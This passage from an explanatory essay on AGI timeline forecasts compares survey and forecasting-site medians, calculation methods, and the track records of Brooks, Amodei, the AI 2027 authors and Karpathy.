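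Progress can also accelerate for reasons outside the loop. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that seemed to begin in 2024, when researchers introduced the first reasoning models, which used a new method of working through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI warned that progress might not have been as fast on tasks whose results are harder to check, and METR gives the same warning about Anthropic's index. METR also thinks Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

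Anthropic has therefore not yet met rwallace's test. One year at about twice the old pace is the best evidence against his theory so far, but a year is too short to count as sustained, and people still direct the research. If the pace doubles again by late 2027 without a matching increase in chips or staff, and other companies see the same, his theory will be hard to defend.

However, AGI could arrive soon without anyone passing the test. If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate, progress that would have taken twenty years will take ten.

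## Why do forecasters' dates range from one year to several decades?

A forecaster can use a faster pace of progress to predict when AGI will arrive only if they already have an estimate of how long it would take without the speed-up. Recent forecasts range from about a year to several decades.

### The forecasts

One of the shortest forecasts comes from the *State of AI Report*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich. In October 2026, he ended his list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article about whether the prediction can be scored, Jason Lee (2026) points out that Benaich did not define AGI.

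The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) expects a much longer wait. Its members include AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting world events. In April and May 2026, its organisers asked when a commercially available AI would be able to outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median answer was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

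These medians are conditional on AGI arriving. The organisers first asked for the chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such an AI existed, and the median answer was 80%. They then asked when this would happen if it happened at all. The experts' answers therefore imply a chance of AGI by 2050 of about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Since the experts gave 2065 as the year by which the conditional chance would be 75%, their unconditional median would be in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because medians of separate answers do not combine exactly.

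Users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected the first general AI much sooner, in November 2030. They gave it a 25% chance of arriving by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. Participants in an online survey about AI progress in 2025 gave a similar median of 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They describe the latest large survey of AI researchers they could find, which dates from 2023. The forecast by Samotsvety (2023), a group of superforecasters who had spent more time than most on AI, is from the same year.

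| Forecast made | Forecasters | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | *State of AI Report* | "AGI", undefined | 2027 (a prediction, not a median) |
| 2026 | Metaculus users | A "weakly general" AI passes a set of tests | September 2027 |
| 2026 | Metaculus users | A general AI passes harder tests, including one of robotics | November 2030 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | AI outperforms 90% of professionals at most non-physical work, at a limited cost | 2047, if before 2100 |
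| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| 2025 | AI Futures Project survey participants | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| January 2023 | Samotsvety | AI passes for human under hostile questioning, compared with a very knowledgeable person who can consult experts | 2041 |

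### How much do definitions explain?

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date depended heavily on the question's wording: it was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires companies to put the machines to work, but respondents were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption. Perhaps "every occupation" made people think of surgeons and salespeople, while "every task" made them think of things computers already do. Whatever the reason, many respondents cannot have had a settled date in mind.

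Forecasting websites need a question that somebody can eventually settle, so they replace AGI with a list of tests. Sarma and colleagues think this makes their dates earlier, since a system can pass a list of tests before it can do most people's jobs. The LEAP question makes dates later because it requires a product on sale below a price limit, and most of the panel must agree that it qualifies. A company could have such an AI internally for a year or more before the AI met those conditions.

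Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability exists, people use it widely, and its effects become visible in the economy or society. AI researchers usually forecast the first stage, and economists usually forecast the last. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects little effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

People disagree even when they use the same definition. Samotsvety's eight forecasters met to discuss a single question, and their median dates ranged from 2034 to 2060. The group's date of 2041 also depends on how their answers are combined. It is the mean, which two late forecasts raise, while the middle of the eight answers is 2038.

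The AI Futures Project participants gave a date twenty years earlier than the LEAP experts did, even though they were forecasting a harder milestone, AI that is better than people at *every* cognitive task. These participants had chosen to take part in a survey about AI progress, which probably attracted people who expected a lot of progress.

Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, tried to separate two kinds of variation in the panel's forecasts. Roughly half came from differences between the experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, they asked the experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or higher, and another quarter at around 30% or lower. The experts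 could hardly have disagreed this much over what counts as solving a famous mathematical problem.

Some of the spread in the table arises because the forecasts were made at different times. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the Metaculus median for general AI was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025. Samotsvety's forecast is from before GPT-4, so it is weak evidence of what the same people would think now.

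Superforecasters as a group have changed their views too. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that 33 of them gave a median 25% chance in 2022 of AGI by 2048, under the Metaculus definition. By the calculation above, LEAP's superforecasters now give about 40% by 2047, under a definition that is probably harder to meet.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) describes how AGI timelines became much shorter after OpenAI's first reasoning models, then lengthened in the second half of 2025 until they were longer than before those models appeared.

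### Three ways to calculate a date

The simplest method is to extend a trend. If a capability doubles every *d* months, and has to grow from *h* to *H*, the wait is

*d* × log₂(*H*/*h*).

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses METR's time horizons to forecast when an automated coder will arrive. It defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had reduced his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He had also decided that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of only one year of work, instead of three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

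In April the best 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours. A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, so Kokotajlo's older figures require about 12 doublings, which would take five and a half years. His newer figures require 10.4 doublings, which would take three and a half years. His actual forecasts were earlier, partly because his group's model allows the doublings to speed up. The calculation still shows how much the date depends on *H*, the horizon an automated coder needs, which nobody has measured.

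A second method starts from an estimate of how much computation the brain does. Kurzweil used a version of it, and Ajeya Cotra developed it much further in 2020. Suppose the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A thirty-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so learning what they know takes about 10²⁴ calculations. The forecaster then estimates when a company will be able to afford a training run of that size. Cotra considered several amounts of computation, from that of one person's lifetime to that of the whole of evolution, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. She later moved the date earlier because progress had been faster than she assumed.

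The largest training runs passed 10²⁴ calculations several years ago without producing AGI. Cotra had allowed for this by giving weight to larger targets, because machines might learn less efficiently than people. The date therefore depends on a guess about how much less efficiently machines learn.

Estimates of the brain's computing power also differ by orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. If it grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes 20 months, so a thousandfold error in the brain estimate moves the forecast date by only five years. If growth slowed to a doubling every two years, the same error would move the date by 20 years.

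The third method uses base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Samotsvety mention that some of their forecasters gave weight to it, and that it made them more sceptical. By Laplace's rule, if something has failed to happen for *n* years, the chance that it will happen within the next *m* years is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

AI became a research field in 1956, so *n* is 70. The rule gives a 25% chance of AGI by about 2050 and a 50% chance by 2097.

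However, there is no particular reason to count years. If one counts research instead, the rule gives an even chance by the time future research equals everything done so far. If the cumulative total doubles every ten years, that will take ten years. If one counts training compute, and it grows fourfold a year, that will take about six months. The rule can therefore support almost any date, depending mostly on the unit chosen.

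### Can computing power keep growing?

People with short timelines often point out that the main causes of recent progress are still operating. Companies are spending more on chips and finding more efficient algorithms. A model's prediction error also falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the computing power used to train it doubles. This pattern has held over a very large range, and nobody has given a convincing reason for it to stop at any particular size.

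Money is an obvious limit. If a training run costs $1 billion and each new one uses four times as much computing power as the last, at the same price per calculation, the cost reaches about $1 trillion after five increases. Cheaper chips will postpone this limit, but they have not improved nearly fast enough to remove it. Electricity may also run short, since new power stations and grid connections take years to build.

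Text is also limited. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2026 and 2032 developers will run out of good public text written by people. Developers can generate new training data with models, or use rewards from tasks whose results can be checked, though many kinds of work offer few such rewards.

Technology companies' willingness to pay for all this is a kind of forecast. In early 2025 the largest planned to spend more than $300 billion that year, mostly on AI infrastructure. Sarma and colleagues take this seriously because the companies stand to lose a lot if they are wrong. But they note that a company might spend mainly for fear of falling behind a rival, and that the biggest spenders make some of the boldest predictions.

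Even if computing power cannot keep growing at this rate, AGI could arrive before it slows. A reasonable person might therefore give AGI a fairly high chance in each of the next few years and a lower chance in each year after that. The median then becomes very sensitive to small differences. Suppose that the chance is 2% in every year after 2031, if AGI has not arrived by then:

| Chance in each year, 2027–2031 | Chance by the end of 2031 | Median |
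|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 2053 |
| 10% | 41% | 2040 |
| 14% | 53% | 2031 |

The first and last forecasters' annual probabilities of AGI arriving differ by nine percentage points, but their median dates are 22 years apart. Neither would be very surprised if AGI arrived in 2030, or if it had not arrived by 2040. A headline that gives only their medians makes their disagreement look larger than it is.

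### What do rising benchmark scores predict?

On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects, GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020. By 2024, several models scored over 86%, close to the level of human experts. People who expect AGI soon see the same pattern in one benchmark after another. Sceptics usually answer that AI has barely affected the economy. Researchers who followed Danish workers, for example, found hardly any effect of AI chatbots on the labour market up to early 2024.

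That study ended before companies had useful coding agents, so it is poor evidence about the models of 2026. A new technology can also take years to show up in productivity figures, because companies first have to reorganise their work and train their staff. If AI is following this pattern, its economic effects would be weak at this stage even if they eventually become enormous. They would also be weak if AI were much less useful than one would think from its scores. Sarma and colleagues doubt that more data of this kind will settle the matter soon.

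On average, people with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise more slowly, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. But some of them expect scores to rise just as fast and think that this means less. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ mainly over what benchmarks show about progress towards general intelligence.

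LEAP's experts seem to share some of Erdil's doubts. Their median date for an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030, and they expected AGI, if it came at all, twenty years later. Like the sceptic of 2010, they evidently believe that much will remain to be done after AI can reliably complete a day's programming.

### How many obstacles are left?

People who work on AI every day can usually list what the models still do badly, such as learning on the job or noticing that their work is dull. If they think each problem can be solved within a year or two, and that different teams can work on them at once, they are likely to forecast artificial general intelligence in three to five years.

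The sceptics reply that a list of remaining obstacles includes only those people have already noticed. When computers could not yet play chess, few researchers thought much about how hard it would be to make a robot clear a table. Solving one problem often reveals the next, so a forecaster who adds up the known problems will tend to give too early a date.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that two of the larger obstacles are that language models lack an internal model of how the world behaves and cannot plan properly. He thinks researchers need a different design. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer, which would hardly have counted as a sceptical forecast in the 2005 debate. Other critics of current methods think the search for a replacement could last into the 2050s.

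Unknown obstacles are a good reason to add time to a forecast, but they give no basis for deciding how much. There may also be unknown shortcuts. Recent surprises have mostly been of that kind, since almost everyone Todd (2026) scored in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* had expected slower progress. A sceptic who always adds twenty years for problems nobody has thought of would never have to change the forecast in response to evidence.

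Optimists have had a similar habit. Analysts who studied old predictions found that forecasters tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were asked. Sarma and colleagues warn that the data are limited, but the pattern would explain why a twenty-year forecast can seem moderate in any decade.

### From invention to widespread use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last stage is usually slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system still has to test it, train its doctors and decide who is responsible when it is wrong.

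Factories were similarly slow to benefit from electricity. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity.

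People who expect faster change reply that software can spread without new wiring. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A very capable AI could also help an office adopt it by learning how the office works, rewriting the old programs and answering the staff's questions. But reorganising a company is much harder than signing up for a chatbot, and an AI would still need legal permission to prescribe drugs.

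Sarma and colleagues count Narayanan and Kapoor among the "economic skeptics", whose doubts mainly concern how fast AI's abilities will change the economy. These doubts matter a great deal for predictions about jobs and growth, but much less for forecasts of when AGI will first exist, because a company can build AGI before other organisations have changed how they work. AI companies also adopt their own products unusually quickly, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

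Even forecasters on Metaculus don't expect AGI to transform the economy instantly. In a forecast by 35 of them, the median for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from 3.4%, which is close to normal, to 11.6%.

### Erdil and Barnett

In March 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two researchers at Epoch AI, discussed their timelines on the organisation's podcast. *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (Grilo, 2025) reproduces part of the conversation. To make their disagreement precise, Erdil and Barnett chose a milestone that did not mention AGI, which was the economy growing by more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, or 2060. Barnett's was 10 to 15 years away, between 2035 and 2040.

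Despite the title, neither of them gave three years for this milestone, which is hard to reach. Suppose that an economy now grows by 2% a year and AI adds three percentage points. After ten years, output will be about a third higher than it would have been without AI. If AI did a share *p* of all work at almost no cost, and people moved into the remaining work, output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). To raise output by a third, *p* would have to be a quarter. In this simplified economy, AI would have to take over about a quarter of all work within a decade, where "all work" includes building houses and looking after patients.

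Whether that happens in 15 years or 35 depends on several of the questions above. Erdil and Barnett discussed why AI still found common sense and acting independently difficult when it was getting so good at reasoning. They also considered whether companies would find enough data to train agents and how well skills learned on one kind of work would carry over to another.

They also discussed whether the transformation would come mainly from superhuman AI researchers or from automating ordinary work. If AI researchers are enough, growth could accelerate soon after a few companies have the right models. If AI has to do ordinary work, it must first become reliable at thousands of different jobs and then spread through the businesses that do them.

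Barnett was much less sure about growth above 30% a year, at which an economy doubles in under three years. He did not know whether growth would go that high even with an AI that was cheap to run and as good as people at everything. He could therefore expect AGI fairly soon and still doubt the highest growth forecasts.

In a similar comparison in 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil gave median forecasts for when nearly all remote work would be automated. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (2027), Cotra's 13 (2036) and Erdil's 40 (2063). All three were forecasting the same milestone, so differences in definition explain little of the 36-year range.

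Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and then earlier since 2023, and his group's November forecast is close to his original one. Cotra now argues that AI is dramatically accelerating AI research. Erdil later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and Epoch AI's review of the 2025 forecasts still associates him with timelines of several decades. Higher benchmark scores alone give him little reason to change his mind, because he never thought they were a good measure of how much work AI could take over.

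## Whose predictions have held up, and what is a programmer's judgement worth?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI for 2050, but many older, shorter-range forecasts have reached their target dates. Most of them concern something much smaller than AGI.

### Ninety-five old predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed 257 AI predictions, going back to 1950, that researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had collected. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range.

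The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert and 13 of the other 33. They found little support for a popular theory that AI researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions where they could estimate the person's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

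Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions looked just like other people's because they misread a column of their spreadsheet. Grace (2016) pointed this out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and they agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model, but they took it to record whether the person making the prediction was an expert. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and several AI researchers appeared on both sides of the comparison.

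Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups' predictions differ widely, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The table doesn't show who was right. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose a career in it, so AGI researchers would probably give early dates even if they knew no more than anyone else.

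Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, all because their dates for AI were too early. A prediction that AI won't arrive before 2200 can be proved wrong only if AI arrives sooner, so until AGI exists, the list of failures will contain only optimists, however mistaken the sceptics are.

### Rodney Brooks and the driverless car

To score a sceptic, one needs predictions about smaller steps. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT and founded several robot companies, has supplied plenty. (He is not the Fred Brooks who wrote about essential and accidental difficulty.)

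Brooks argued in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019) that an AI with human-level abilities ought to be able to drive, so it cannot arrive before a car that can drive itself anywhere. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to join the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI must be at least that far away, and probably much further, because he thought driving needed only a small part of human intelligence. He had given 2200 as his date for AGI in a survey of 18 people, and he now wished he had said 2300.

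The argument works only if AGI has to be able to drive, which many definitions do not require. A commenter also quoted interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by decades of gradual spread. Brooks replied that Urmson had clearly said cars able to drive anywhere were 30 to 50 years away. But even if Brooks read Urmson correctly, the argument takes its date from Urmson's forecast, and anyone who expects AGI that can drive by 2030 will think that forecast was wrong.

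Brooks was right about self-driving cars in the short run. In 2019, Elon Musk told investors that a million Teslas would have the hardware to drive themselves the next year. People took this to mean a million driverless taxis by the end of 2020. Brooks correctly predicted that there would be none.

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and space travel, which he scores every year. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall. For example, his prediction that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027 offended some readers. In 2025 they made up less than 8.5%.

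Brooks did less well on AI. He predicted that the field would agree on a "next big thing" between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published the key paper. Language models fit this description, and the transformer paper had appeared in 2017. But he admits he had no idea that the next big thing would be language models.

His record also looks better because of how he worded and scored his predictions. Most of them say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so he is right whether it happens a year later or never. He predicted that robots that help elderly people wash and get out of bed would arrive no earlier than 2028. He now thinks they are much further off, and he counts the prediction as correct.

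Whether a prediction has failed can also depend on definitions. Brooks predicted that, before 2032, no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose where to get in and out, even within part of a city. Waymo already seems to offer one, but he doesn't accept that his prediction failed, because people still help the cars remotely. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, but they sent so many requests for confirmation to the company's staff that some cars waited and blocked the streets. Relying on staff in this way is a weakness, but most passengers would say that driverless taxis already exist.

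Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a review from the summer of 2026, he loosened his criteria to count services like Waymo's. This makes the prediction easier to disprove, but it still looks safe, since Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.

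Brooks's predictions about how slowly machines would enter the physical world have therefore held up well. His record is much weaker evidence about AI that works at a computer, where he did not foresee the most important development.

### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. According to Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and decide the overall design.

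Six months later, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged that the prediction had not quite come true. Amodei told Salesforce's head, Marc Benioff, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said he meant many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood Research estimated that AI was writing about half of the code Anthropic merged. Even if Amodei was read charitably as having meant only his own company, Redwood expected the share to reach 90% between 9 and 15 months after the original prediction.

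The figure then rose quickly. In January 2026, according to Observer, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. In March, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) returned to Amodei's prediction after a year. Its author had expected to laugh at it, but thought AI might well be writing 90% or more of all new lines of code. Amodei seems to have been right about the direction, but the change took two or three times as long as he predicted.

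The prediction was also less impressive than it sounded. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people could not review the code fast enough.

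In January 2026 Amodei predicted that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within 6 to 12 months. With a month left, AI looks likely to miss that deadline too, since in October OpenAI's agents were failing at more than half of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks. Anthropic has also predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that this would be clearly wrong by the middle of that year.

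### What the authors of AI 2027 predicted

The AI Futures Project published its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. When the group later gave dates around 2030, several newspapers reported that it had postponed its forecast by years.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that these reports compared a mode with a median. 2027 was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians were later because they also gave some probability to a very long wait. The table shows how two of the authors' medians have changed. The authors define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

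| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The newspapers were right that the dates had moved back, but the shift was two to four years, less than they suggested. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues brought the dates forward again by about a year and a half, and the forecast the group published in November gives even earlier ones. Forecasters should change their minds on new evidence, but nobody should plan around the exact year when a median moves this much in a few months.

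Their uncertainty is very wide in any case. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027 and October 2070.

AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast reality moved compared with the prediction for each number in the scenario. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose surprisingly slowly. The scenario had them rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%, which was about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at around $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion.

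The 65% figure depends on debatable choices. The group averaged the results by category, but averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, because the group had originally published a graph with a mistake. By August the group had revised the overall pace to 70–90%.

The scenario put full automation of coding in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress runs at 65% of the predicted pace, those 23 months become 35, and the date moves to March 2028. At 70–90% of the pace, the date falls between about June 2027 and January 2028. The calculation assumes that the last steps will be no harder, relative to the prediction, than the first ones were, which a sceptic would dispute.

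### Eighteen months of underestimates

In October 2026 Todd, who wrote 80,000 Hours' case for AGI by 2030, compared many people's forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd suggests that what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen months, which fits Amodei's prediction about code.

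Todd's method was to take forecasts that people had already published, including his own, and set them beside what happened. These are some of the largest misses:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
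| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI will solve an unsolved mathematical problem of Millennium Prize stature | about 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered the survey in the last row, and their median forecast was about 28 years too late.

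The comparison has weaknesses. Todd chose which forecasts to include, scored some of his own by eye, and judged company leaders by a rule of thumb. Several of the misses are also not independent, because a model that is unexpectedly good at reasoning will beat the forecasts for both mathematics and competitive programming.

Todd also mostly compared central estimates with outcomes, without scoring people's probabilities. One common method, the Brier score, is

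(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability someone gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027, so he scores 0.93², or about 0.86. Somebody who had said 50% would score 0.25. A fair ranking would average such scores over many unrelated questions.

Other evidence is less one-sided. Respondents to a survey about AI progress in 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

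Still, even specialists who follow the measurements closely have been surprised. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she already thought this was much too low, because the newest model had reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure was about a working week.

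Todd's findings are consistent with Rodney Brooks's good forecasting record. Forecasters have recently underestimated progress in mathematics and code, while enthusiasts have greatly overestimated progress in self-driving cars and household robots. Programmers work mostly in the first area, so they should be cautious about using progress in one area to predict progress in the other.

### What programmers are in a position to judge

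In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein described when an expert's intuition deserves trust. The environment has to be regular enough for the same signs to lead to the same results, and the expert needs plenty of practice with prompt feedback. Chess players, for example, meet both conditions.

Programmers get the practice and feedback they need to learn to judge delays and defects. A programmer who says that a change to the billing system will take a month, not a week, has probably made many similar changes and seen how long each one took. A compiler reports some mistakes in seconds, and users report others within days. Even so, people can misread the feedback, as the developers in METR's study did when they thought AI had sped them up.

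Nobody has had this kind of practice at predicting the arrival of AGI, which will happen at most once. Armstrong and Sotala compared AI forecasting with a list of properties of tasks that experts do well, drawn partly from Kahneman and Klein. AI forecasting clearly had only one of these properties, which is that people expect some errors.

They also distinguished between hard work and insight. Experienced managers can often estimate how long a project will take if it mainly needs hard work, especially when other people are doing it, but hardly anyone can predict when somebody will have a new idea. They gave the example that mathematicians seldom tried to predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. A programmer's experience is therefore useful if AGI needs only more engineering, and much less so if it needs a discovery.

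But programmers who use coding agents every day get prompt feedback on what the agents can do, so their judgement of current agents is valuable.

### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, drew on his experience when he told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away. Fortune (2025) reported that he also accused companies of exaggerating what their agents could do. According to Willison (2025), a programmer, Karpathy used "agent" to mean something like an employee or an intern. The day before, Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents under a different definition.

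Karpathy's main analogy was with self-driving cars. Ojha's *Building Ghosts, Not Summoning God* summarises it as the "march of nines", in which each further nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much effort as reaching the first 90%. A car that works 90% of the time makes an impressive demonstration but is not safe to ride in unattended.

This is compatible with METR's exponential trend, though it sounds like an argument against rapid progress. Each new nine cuts the error rate tenfold, which lets an agent complete jobs about ten times as long. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10), so each nine takes about 23 months at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, or about a year at the recent rate of one every 3.6 months.

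Going from 90% to 99.999% requires four more nines, which would take nearly eight years at the older rate and about four at the newer one. Karpathy's estimate of a decade is therefore close to what the march of nines implies if progress returns to the older rate. The calculation is rough, because agents' errors are not independent. Coding agents also have an advantage over cars because they can often run a test and fix a mistake before it does harm, so people can use them long before they reach 99.999%.

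Karpathy soon changed his mind about coding agents. In November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand, and in December agents wrote about 80% of it. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he called this the biggest change to his work in roughly two decades of programming. He still told people to watch the agents "like a hawk", because they made wrong assumptions, failed to ask questions and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

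In February Karpathy said that agents had barely worked before December but had worked since, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. In March, after an automated experiment ran without his help, he wrote that "this is what post-agi feels like". He gave no new date for AGI in any of these posts. He could believe without contradiction that agents now write most of his code and that an AI employee is years away, because he still supplied the judgement, taste and oversight.

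Many other programmers had a similar experience. Twyman's *Daily AI Report from D.C* describes how the 80,000 Hours podcaster Rob Wiblin decided in early 2026 that AI was in a slump. Two months later he took it back, citing tens of thousands of programmers who had been saying since December that agents were now really good. According to Exame's *Para um dos fundadores da OpenAI, o vibe coding mudou a setor* (2026), Cherny said that he had not edited code by hand for more than two months, though he also complained of unnecessarily complicated code.

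Enthusiasts post more than people who tried an agent and were unimpressed, so the number of such posts is weak evidence about the average programmer. Spending is better evidence. Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

Karpathy was probably right about the agents both times, since the models had changed in between. His reversal shows how quickly even an accurate judgement of current tools goes out of date. A programmer's opinion of agents, whether favourable or not, should therefore come with a date and the name of the model.

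### How much should a bug change a forecast?

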